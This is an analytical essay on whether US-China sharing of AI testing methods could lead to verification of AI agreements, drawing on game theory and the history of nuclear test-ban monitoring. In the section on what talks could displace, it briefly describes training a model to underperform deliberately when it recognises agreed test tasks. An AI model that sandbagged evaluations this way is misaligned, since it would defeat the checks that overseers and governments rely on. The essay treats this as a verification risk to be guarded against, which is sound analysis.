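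In its common guide, completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers always score answers the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings when measuring the most a model can do. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, so identical prompts could hide a dangerous ability. Two governments could therefore agree on scoring and still not know how hard the other had tried to get a good performance from its model. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results or test agents and safeguards.

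UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to focus particularly on agents next. It also summarises an argument by Canada's institute that evaluators should state their purpose and methods openly but withhold hazardous biological and cyber datasets. If partners withhold tasks on the most dangerous subjects, rivals almost certainly will too, and those are the subjects on which rivals most need to understand each other's results.

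### What a better test is worth

Suppose Washington thinks an unreleased Chinese model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Beijing tests the model and reports that it scored "below threshold". The test gives this result for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. Of 200 such models, half dangerous, an honest tester would report 95 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones as below the threshold. Washington should therefore put the chance that the model is dangerous at 60 in 155, or 39%.

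Suppose American testers show their Chinese counterparts how to elicit better performance from models, and the miss rate falls to 20%. An honest tester would then report only 20 dangerous models as below the threshold, along with the same 95 safe ones. The chance that a model reported this way is dangerous would fall to 17%. This large improvement does not require Washington to change its opinion of Beijing.

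But Washington might also think there is an even chance that Beijing would report "below threshold" whatever the test showed. The better test then lowers the chance of danger only from 45% to 38%. The table shows how the two problems interact.

| Chance that the reporter always says "below" | Test misses 60% of dangerous models | Test misses 20% | Test misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 17% | 0% |
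| 10% | 40% | 23% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 38% | 34% |

If the chance of a false report is 50%, Washington would still think it 34% likely that the model is dangerous, even with a perfect test. Inspectors who cut the chance of a false report to 10% would not help much either if the test still missed 60% of dangerous models, because the estimated chance of danger would fall only from 45% to 40%. Combining inspectors with a better test would lower it to 23%, a fall of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 from the better test alone and 5 from the inspectors alone. Shared methods are therefore most valuable when something else keeps the reporter honest.

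A report that a model is dangerous is easier to believe than a report that it is safe. If Beijing reported that its model was above the threshold, and the test missed 20% of dangerous models, Washington should think it 94% likely that the model was dangerous. The possibility that Beijing is dishonest doesn't change this figure, because a dishonest government would always report "below". Rivals that shared only methods could therefore still warn each other effectively, unless one had a reason to exaggerate, perhaps to look stronger or to make the other slow down.

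### Whether small steps grow

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood set out how hostile states could move from small concessions to larger ones. He called the strategy graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces that it wants to reduce tension and says exactly what it will do first. It invites the other side to respond, but carries out its concession on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing. The rival must be able to verify the concession. The government continues for a while even if it gets no response, makes larger concessions if it gets one, and keeps enough strength to defend itself and answer any attempt to exploit it.

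In the case of AI, Washington might announce that it would share a retired set of cyber tests on 1 March, and invite Beijing to do the same. If Beijing did, Washington could follow with newer tests, and later with the elicitation techniques that worked best on published models. If Beijing sent nothing, Washington would make one or two more small gestures and then stop.

Psychologists tested Osgood's strategy mostly by having students play repeated games against a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled. Svenn Lindskold, who ran many of these experiments, reviewed the research in 1978 and found broad support for the strategy. In a 1983 study, he and his colleagues reported that it drew cooperation even from players who had earlier competed. But in these games each player soon sees what the other has done. A government that receives Beijing's test files cannot see what Beijing is doing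 with its secret models, which is the conduct it most wants to influence.

Kydd's work on reassurance gives reasons to start small, but not too small. In the harsher version of the promise game, where a betrayed state gets −4, two governments that are each 70% confident the other is trustworthy would not risk the full agreement. But they could try a smaller one first, with every payoff multiplied by some fraction *s*, and go on to the full agreement only if both kept their word.

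A trustworthy government would gladly take the smaller risk, because it could lead to the full agreement with a trustworthy partner. An untrustworthy one has to decide whether to pretend to be trustworthy. In a first step *s* times the size of the full agreement, it gets 2.4*s* on average if it cheats and 0.2*s* if it cooperates, so it gives up 2.2*s* by pretending. Pretending also lets it exploit a trustworthy rival in the full agreement, which raises its average payoff there from 1 to 2.4. It will therefore pretend unless 2.2*s* is more than 1.4, so the first step deters pretending only if it is more than about 64% as large as the full agreement. If the first step is a tenth as large, an untrustworthy government gives up 0.22 by pretending and gains 1.4.

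Adding an even smaller step at the beginning would not help, because an untrustworthy government would cooperate in it and wait to cheat at the next one. Governments that completed many low-stakes exchanges would therefore learn little about each other's intentions until they reached a step where an untrustworthy government would lose a lot by pretending to be trustworthy. If they expected to go on dealing with each other indefinitely, fear of losing future benefits might keep even a selfish government cooperating, but neither side would have learned what the other wanted.

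Small steps also limit the damage if the rival turns out to be untrustworthy, and they give both bureaucracies practice in handling sensitive exchanges. Two suspicious governments seem very unlikely to begin with a step 64% as large as the final agreement, and Kydd's model does not require one that large if their initial trust is high enough. But advocates of starting small still have to explain how the larger steps will come about.

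The joint tests offer limited encouragement on this point. They grew from three institutes giving a model school maths problems to nine institutes testing agents on fraud and hacking. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) then ran a separate test of whether agents leak sensitive data in routine use, a problem the larger group had noticed. But there is little sign that members exposed more of their secrets as the tests became larger and harder. The first two rounds used published models, and Seah and colleagues stress that the third was mainly about methods, not what the models could do. Partners who already shared intelligence in other settings had little need to prove themselves to each other, so their experience cannot show whether rivals would go further.

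### Whether experts change their governments' minds

Political scientists call a group of experts who shape policy across borders an epistemic community. Peter Haas defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to these experts when they are uncertain about a technical problem, and the experts can then influence what officials think their country's interests are.

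Emanuel Adler applied the idea to arms control in a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*. He argued that American strategists and scientists developed the theory of nuclear arms control in the late 1950s, that it entered policy when some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. In his account, experts supply new ideas and politicians select the ones that suit their purposes, so the American experts needed standing with their own government before they could have much influence on the Soviet one.

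AI testing seems a good candidate for this process. Few ministers can judge for themselves whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a methods exchange could give experts in both countries common standards for judging evidence. If testers from both countries agreed that a popular hacking test missed a dangerous ability, each group could warn its own government. A Chinese minister who would dismiss the warning from an American source as propaganda might accept it from a Chinese laboratory.

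Contact alone does not seem to be enough, though. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and has kept that position. Over the same period, the American and Chinese governments cooperated much less on AI. A defender of the premise could reply that most of these researchers were academics with no role in government, and that staff at official testing institutes are better placed to influence policy.

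Staff of official institutes also have less freedom. In December 2025 the American institute, CAISI, hosted the network's members in San Diego. It later wrote that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, and promised to continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. An official with this brief can still persuade colleagues at home that a Chinese proposal is sound, but will probably be judged by what the United States gets out of it. An official who seems too sympathetic to Beijing could lose the influence that made the contact useful.

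Politicians can also change what the experts work on. The network began as a group of "AI safety institutes". It has since dropped "safety" from its name and refocused on the science of measurement, with the stated aim of supporting confident adoption of AI. This fits Adler's view that politicians select among the experts' ideas. The technical work survived a change in political priorities, which is a strength, but it did so by moving towards the subjects governments found easiest to support.

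A methods exchange would probably help experts in both countries understand each other's work better, and sometimes let them correct a mistake at home. Whether this changes policy depends more on who their ministers listen to than on how often the experts meet.

### Why inspection may not follow

The final step in the argument is from sharing methods to verification. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain why states often fail to take this step. Arms control requires monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that monitoring can also reveal secrets that would help a rival attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency is enough to show compliance without revealing too much. They find evidence that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during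 the Cold War.

The trade-off can rule out an agreement that both sides want. With the payoffs of the harsher promise game, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 50%. Suppose a state has ten large data centres, any of which could hide a forbidden project. Inspectors then need to visit six, which gives them a 60% chance of finding it. If each visit exposes secrets worth 0.15 to the host, the host loses 0.9 over six visits. A trustworthy host will accept that loss because a working agreement is worth 2 more than mutual cheating. If each visit exposes secrets worth 0.4, the host would lose 2.4 over six visits, so it would tolerate at most five.

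Sharing a testing method does not by itself change these numbers, but it could lead to inspections that reveal less. If both sides had agreed on a test that returned only "above" or "below", an inspector would not need to read the model's code or see its answers. That might reduce the burden of a visit from 0.4 to a level the host could accept. This is probably the best argument that agreement on methods helps verification.

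AI also makes the trade-off worse in one respect. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model, whereas examining a missile doesn't let an inspector take it. A government with the stronger models would therefore risk more by admitting inspectors, and it might refuse terms that its rival considered fair.

### What verification needs besides a test

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. One example is a rule requiring developers to test how much leading models would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. The paper divides verification into four tasks, shown in the first four rows of the table. The last row is a problem it treats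 separately.

| What a verifier has to establish | What a shared test contributes | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The declared models and their outputs came from the declared process | Nothing | Records from the chips, or a way to re-run part of the work |
| The reported test results are true | The tasks and scoring rules | A way to run the test that neither side can rig and that exposes no secrets |
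| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Nothing | An account of how the chips spent their time |
| Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Nothing | Intelligence, whistleblowers or a way to track chips |
| A passing score means an acceptable risk | A starting point | Evidence that connects scores to harm in the real world |

Exchanging methods covers part of the second row and perhaps some of the last. The other three rows matter just as much, since a government could run the agreed test honestly on one model while training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

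Baker and colleagues describe six ways of filling the gaps. Three rely on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They think each method could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that together the six would make up for one another's weaknesses.

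The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but it is uncertain how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie. The hardware methods could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Built-in security features also require a government to trust the chips' supplier, which may be a company in the rival's country.

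Accounting for chip time is a single row of the table, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The host declares what the chips did, and inspectors confirm 6.9 million hours of it, perhaps by re-running samples of the work. If a forbidden training run needs 2 million chip-hours, the remaining 300,000 are not enough. But a cheat could use the unexplained hours every month and finish in seven months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total. Scher and Thiergart add that developers may be able to spread a training run across many small sites, so they prefer to track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, or check where new chips are by timing their responses to servers around the world.

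Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the approaches they examined would need years of research and development before they could be used. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), argue that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on how well states can verify them. If both are right, states that wait for a political breakthrough before developing verification technology could miss the opportunity.

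Governments could move directly from comparing methods to trying out verification. They could take a model that anyone can download, seal it in a computer that both sides had examined, run the agreed test and see whether either side could fake the result. This would put no secret model at risk. Baker and colleagues recommend driving the research with pilot programmes and attempts to break proposed systems. An exchange that included such a pilot would be a much more plausible stepping stone than one that produced only documents.

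### What talks could displace

An exchange could also leave both governments worse off if it made them overconfident. In the earlier example, there is an even chance that the reporter always says "below threshold", so after such a report Washington should think it 38% likely that the Chinese model is dangerous. An official who forgot that the reporter might always say "below" would put the chance at 17%, the figure for an honest reporter. If Washington took extra precautions whenever it put the chance above 25%, this mistake would lead it to drop them. Years of friendly meetings could make the mistake more likely.

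Detailed knowledge of a test could also help a government cheat on it. The government could train a model to perform badly when it recognised the agreed tasks, then invite inspectors to run them. Checking that the test had run correctly would not expose the deception. Each side could reduce this risk by holding back some tasks of its own, but this would make the results harder to compare.

Talks on methods might also replace harder steps. The few officials who know enough to negotiate inspections are largely the same people who would attend the talks. A leader under pressure to act on AI could point to the talks as a response. A government that did not want inspections could propose another round on terminology whenever the subject came up. Delay would particularly suit a government that expected to be much stronger in a few years.

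This objection is strongest when the harder step is available. For now it mostly isn't, because the hardware isn't ready and both governments have reasons to refuse intrusive visits, given the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The exchange is more likely to displace research on verification by keeping officials busy with protocols. That loss would grow as the technology improved, and an exchange that was harmless in 2026 could become an excuse for avoiding the harder step a few years later.

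A government that suspected its rival of stalling could propose the pilot test on a published model. An honest government would risk little by agreeing, so a refusal would reveal more about the rival's intentions than another year of meetings. Acceptance would reveal less, but it would give both sides a verification tool that they had tried to break.

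## What the nuclear record shows

Between 1958 and 1990, American and Soviet scientists compared ways of detecting nuclear tests, installed instruments in each other's countries and measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. American officials also told the Soviets about locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being fired without authority. In some cases one side shared only a method, and in others it shared access to a secret site or the result of a measurement. The exchange that Bessent expects with China would apparently be limited to methods, so it matters what was shared in each case.

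### The Geneva experts

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, largely because radioactive fallout had alarmed people worldwide. Washington wanted a working control system before any ban, and Moscow wanted the ban first. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive at George Washington University. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first study how to detect secret tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed to the study in May.

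Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They decided that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air, and that sound travelling through water would reveal those at sea. Underground explosions were harder. The only sign of a deep one is the shaking it causes, and about ten earthquakes a day shake the ground as much as a small nuclear bomb. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the experts had records of only one contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons the year before. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

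The experts distinguished bombs from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it first fall at some of them. The Western experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations for each event, so the smallest bomb they could identify depended on how many stations, or "control posts", there were worldwide.

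At the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts, the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. Two American physicists calculated that detecting most one-kiloton explosions would take about 650, which the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, called unacceptable. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a network of intermediate size, and the conference adopted it.

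| Network | Posts on land | What its supporters expected it to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | Explosions down to 1 kiloton, with help from ordinary earthquake stations |
| American calculation | About 650 | 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British proposal, adopted in August 1958 | 160–170 | 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |
| The same network, after new American data | 160–170 | 90% of events of about 20 kilotons or more |

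The adopted plan also included about ten ships, which is presumably why the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave a total of 170 to 180.

The experts mostly exchanged methods, but also some results. When the Soviets claimed that listening posts could hear explosions at very long range, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of nuclear tests and showed that the range was much shorter. The Soviets accepted the correction. They also made concessions that Moscow disliked far more, agreeing to 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil with at least 30 staff each, foreign observers on Soviet aircraft collecting air samples, and, in principle, inspections of the sites of suspicious events.

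All of this committed Moscow to little at the time, since the experts could only make recommendations. It still changed minds, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account Scoville wrote for the CIA. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets meant to test in secret while the West stopped, but every Western representative he discussed the question with had changed his view by the end. His best evidence against the suspicion was that the Soviets kept pressing for a network that could detect one-kiloton explosions, when a government planning to cheat would have readily accepted the Western offer to settle for five.

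This is the kind of evidence the sceptic asks for, because an untrustworthy government would avoid such an act, and it came out of a discussion of methods. But it was weaker evidence than Scoville thought. The Soviets wanted one-kiloton sensitivity from about 100 posts, which could not have provided it, and a government planning to cheat might have welcomed a network that everyone overestimated. Scoville himself reported that the Soviets made detection look easy throughout.

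### How new data reopened the agreement

In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada. They shook the ground only about 60% as strongly as seismologists had expected from the 1957 test, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how officials from across the government decided to respond at the end of December. Seismologists had advised them, on admittedly inadequate data, that the Geneva claims about five-kiloton events "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". The officials agreed to reopen the question and to tell the Soviet delegation before the American press. John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, thought good faith with the Soviets was worth the risk of a leak.

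The courtesy achieved little. The American ambassador told the Soviets on 5 January 1959, and for months they refused to consider the data because the instruments were not exactly the ones that the experts had specified. Scientists from both sides finally met to discuss the data in November and December. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they argued over the same records. One dispute was about how strongly a bomb of a given size shakes the ground. With *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for the bomb's yield in kilotons, the Americans fitted the records with

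*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviets with

*M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*.

For a one-kiloton bomb, log *Y* is 0, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the number of earthquakes a year that would look like a small bomb depended on the formula. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviets estimated 3,000 in their final report.

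The Soviets had reached their formula partly by leaving out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The American mathematician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way". Each scientist's position matched his nationality. In the American delegation, Albert Latter, an opponent of a test ban, and Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter, agreed with each other against the Soviets. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were uncertain enough to allow both readings. This weakens the hope that experts with shared methods will give their governments the same advice, because these experts had the same records and a jointly agreed report.

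Latter had also worked out a way to defeat the network. Setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of up to 300. Bethe later recalled that when he and Latter presented the theory, the Russians seemed stunned, because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Any honest discussion of tests has to cover how someone might beat them. American testers would face the same awkwardness if they explained to Chinese colleagues how a state could train a model to fail an agreed test on purpose.

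In March 1960 the Soviets exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and told the Americans that it had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Nobody believed them, and Latter rejected the claim because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right, because seismic waves travel more strongly from that region than from Nevada.

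If the Americans had believed the claim, they might have noticed a fault in the treaty the two sides were discussing. It would have banned underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The limit later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, so it would have been four times as strict for the Soviets. Two governments that adopted the same danger threshold for AI could make a similar mistake if their shared test brought out more of the abilities of one country's models than of the other's.

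### The treaty of 1963

The talks went on for years without settling how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. In late 1962 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten a year and Khrushchev was offering two or three. The Soviet Union had already abandoned its halt on testing in August 1961 and begun its largest series yet, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. This fits Scoville's 1958 prediction that Moscow would openly leave an agreement before it risked exposure for cheating. But an American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the halt, so the West had come to think better of Soviet intentions without learning what those scientists were working on.

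In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The treaty has no verification provisions, because each government expected to detect forbidden tests with its own equipment. American officials had suggested a ban of this kind in December 1958 as a fallback if the talks failed. The Geneva conference probably helped by establishing that the Americans and Soviets both thought the forbidden tests were easy to detect. But much else had changed by 1963. Fallout had risen sharply after the large test series of 1961 and 1962, and American strategists had less use for very large bombs. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had convinced both governments that they needed better relations.

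Fear that underground tests would go undetected helped prevent a complete ban, and the fear was largely mistaken. Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. By the end of the 1960s they already had the monitoring capability that Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the Geneva network. Most of the improvement came from research that the American government funded because of the dispute. Barth reports that the Defense Department increased spending on seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and with four other countries they carried out more than 1,500 such tests over the next three decades.

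### Seismometers near the test sites

American seismologists spent those years studying Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted his country's tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, partly because it could not be sure of catching violations.

An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), tried to answer this objection itself. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. Seismologists from American universities were recording in Kazakhstan by July. A quarter century earlier, Soviet negotiators had treated foreign monitoring on their territory as a cover for spying.

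The Soviet Union had given the Americans access but withheld the most important result. When it resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. An equivalent arrangement for AI might let a foreign non-profit run its own software in a Chinese data centre but require it to stop whenever a secret model was running.

The Americans still learned that the ground in that part of Kazakhstan was very quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, so small explosions there would be easier to detect than many people had assumed. In 1987 the team also recorded chemical explosions of known size, which helped it interpret other signals from the region.

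This knowledge would stay useful after the stations were gone, since the Soviets could not change the rock or make the Americans forget what they had learned about it. Letting foreigners measure that ground would have put a government that planned to evade a future test ban at a lasting disadvantage, but would have done little harm to one that meant to keep it, so the stations were better evidence of Soviet intentions than the paper concessions of 1958. This evidence was limited, because a test ban was only a possibility and Moscow also gained much favourable publicity from the visitors.

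In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviets accepted monitoring on their territory, but it dropped the demand before the Reykjavik summit that October. NRDC's stations gave supporters of a ban evidence against the claim that Moscow would never let inspectors in. In September 1986 the Soviet government also agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its soil, under a European security agreement unrelated to NRDC's work. Gorbachev was opening up the country in many ways at once, and NRDC's project was probably more a result of this than a cause. The project did lead to another in 1989, when NRDC and its Soviet scientific partners measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to see whether inspectors could detect such weapons on ships.

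### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments had a more specific quarrel about measurement. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. According to the National Security Archive, President Nixon accepted a threshold because Moscow kept insisting on a complete ban, which senior Pentagon officials opposed. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and many seismologists replied that the administration was misreading the evidence.

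They disagreed about how to convert a magnitude into a yield. Seismologists settled on the formula *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for a typical Nevada test, and *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the part of the Soviet site where the largest tests took place. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons there would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would put the same test at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the legal limit.

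American officials corrected for differences at the Soviet site, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. The administration held that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons might mean a true yield anywhere from 75 to 300. Many seismologists thought they could cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3 if they had data from a few Soviet explosions of known yield.

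From 1983 the administration promoted a different method, hydrodynamic measurement. Engineers drill a hole a few metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable, and surface equipment tracks how quickly the intact part shortens. A larger bomb drives the shock wave outward faster, so the wave's speed gives the yield. The method does not depend on how well the region carries seismic waves. But the inspectors have to be at the site for weeks, next to a live weapon, and their cable can pick up signals that reveal something about the weapon's design. The method also works only for tests that the host announces, and poorly for small ones. Critics suspected that the administration, which did not want a complete test ban, liked the method partly because it could never verify one.

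As in 1959, each government argued for the method that suited the treaty it wanted. This time the two sides tested both methods on the same explosions. Reagan and Gorbachev approved the Joint Verification Experiment at their December 1987 summit. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team spent weeks at the other's site, drilling and laying cables beside the bomb. The governments also exchanged the previously secret yields of several earlier tests.

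The plan called for bombs of 100 to 150 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the size of the Soviet explosion from its seismic waves alone, combining the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface. They used formulas that seismologists had already worked out and got 113 kilotons, which was within the planned range. The result supported the seismologists who had said that distant instruments could estimate yields if properly calibrated.

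In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that let either side take hydrodynamic measurements at the other's site for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and use seismic stations on the other's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, inspectors could visit the site and take rock samples. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September, and it came into force in December. Its verification rules were stricter than those of almost any earlier arms agreement, but the Americans never used them on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last one in October.

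This exchange went far beyond method. Swapping handbooks on cables and seismometers would not have settled the dispute, which was mainly about how seismic waves travelled from the Soviet test site. Settling it took a bomb of known size exploded there and measured by people whom Washington believed. The AI equivalent would be for American testers to run their own test on an unreleased Chinese model inside a Chinese laboratory, while Chinese testers did the same with an American model in California. Moscow and Washington each exposed a secret site and risked exposing a weapon design, but they limited the risk by choosing the bombs themselves, and neither had to show the other its newest design.

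### Sharing the idea of a lock

American officials had also worried that someone might fire a Soviet weapon without Moscow's permission. The United States had developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Soviet locks would make Americans safer too. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at a conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. He explained the idea but kept the engineering secret. The Soviets did fit their own controls to their weapons, though it is hard to tell how much the American example influenced them.

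Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States has helped some nuclear states with safety and security technology and not others. He puts more weight on the technology's complexity than on fear of giving away military advantages. An engineer can grasp the idea of a coded lock from a speech, but building one into a modern warhead so that a thief cannot bypass it takes skills that people learn by working together. Scientists will pass on those skills only if they already trust each other. Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China and Russia after the Cold War, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. In the 1990s, Russian and American weapons scientists built close working relations and shared a great deal. Chinese weapons scientists also took an interest in American locks, but the United States held back, and the laboratories' contacts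 with China ended amid accusations that Chinese spies had stolen warhead designs.

On this account, the most useful kind of sharing requires trust first, which is a problem for the idea that exchanging AI testing methods can create trust from nothing. Officials can explain a scoring rule in a document, much as McNaughton explained a lock in a speech. But getting the best performance out of a model over a week-long cyberattack takes hands-on skill, and testers who have it would probably need to teach it in person. If Ding is right, Washington and Beijing could share procedures now but would struggle to share elicitation skills until their testers knew each other much better.

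RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a related lesson from the locks, that years of contact between experts make later cooperation possible. But it warns that helping China make its AI safer could also make that AI more capable, and suggests that talks on risk management and incident reporting may be less risky than technical cooperation.

The United States gave up very little by sharing the idea of locks on nuclear weapons, and Moscow could learn almost nothing about American intentions from it. Even a government that hoped to defeat the Soviet Union would have wanted Soviet weapons locked, because an unauthorized launch would have hurt it just as badly. The idea was useful whether or not the Americans showed good faith. The same holds for tests of whether AI could help terrorists, whom both governments fear.

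### What the cases can prove

Historians and advocates tend to remember the exchanges that produced results, such as the Joint Verification Experiment, which has admirers partly because a treaty followed it. Few people remember the joint research on detecting explosions that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in principle in 1960. Washington indefinitely postponed the programme's small nuclear explosions because the two sides could not agree on safeguards against using them to design weapons. The Soviets had some reason to worry, since the Pentagon planned to use the explosions to study weapons effects.

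A more recent failure involves China and the United States, which opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. The shared centre and years of technical contact did not prevent this, though experts from both countries met there for unofficial talks in July 2026.

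Political change could also have produced both the exchanges and the treaties. Hydrodynamic measurement was available years before 1988, but the Soviets refused it until Gorbachev decided to seek agreements with Washington. By December 1987, when the two leaders approved the experiment, he had already signed a treaty that let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, without any earlier joint experiment on missiles. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that U.S.-Chinese nuclear cooperation also came after a political opening, in the early 1970s.

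The record from 1958 to 1963 supports the same conclusion. The two sides agreed on a method by August 1958 but did not sign a treaty until 1963, and that treaty did not use the method. Technical progress did not produce a complete ban either. Seismologists could monitor underground tests well enough by the late 1960s, but governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

The case for working on methods early is that they may then be ready when leaders want a treaty. In 1963 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all apparently favoured a complete ban, but the belief that nobody could monitor underground tests did much to prevent one. Better seismology might have let them use an opportunity that did not return for decades. When Kennedy sent a delegation to Moscow that July to try again, its only seismologist, Frank Press, could not get a meeting with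 Soviet seismologists, who were all said to be away from the city. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would pass a full ban, so seismology may not have been the deciding factor. In the late 1980s the technical work was done at a time when there was political will for a treaty, and the experiment settled an argument that had helped hold one up for more than a decade. Gorbachev's wish for agreements might have produced a treaty anyway, but probably not so quickly, and perhaps not with such strict rules.

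### Bombs and models

The most important difference from AI is that anyone with the right instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Six stations of a new American network, none of them in the Soviet Union, picked up the first Soviet underground test in 1961, as did a station in Sweden. As soon as the Americans learned more about Soviet rock, they could therefore apply that knowledge to signals they were already receiving, and even to records of old tests, without needing Soviet agreement to each measurement.

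A test run on a secret AI model gives off no such signal. From outside, a rival might see that a data centre is using a lot of power, but it cannot tell which model is running or what that model can do. Washington could apply Beijing's methods to published Chinese models, but not to the secret ones that worry it most. Sharing methods could help nuclear rivals check each other independently, but between AI rivals it mostly improves the checks that each side has to be trusted to run on itself.

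AI evaluations also measure something less stable than a bomb's yield, which is a physical quantity that measurement does not change. A model's score varies with the test conditions, and its developer can lower it on purpose. Seismologists spent about a decade working out what Soviet signals meant, and their answer stayed true because the rock did not change. AI testers have to keep replacing their tests as models improve.

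Governments also owned their nuclear weapons, so they could decide to show a rival a test site. Private companies own most of the leading American AI models, so Washington would need their cooperation to offer Beijing anything like the access Soviet scientists had in Nevada.

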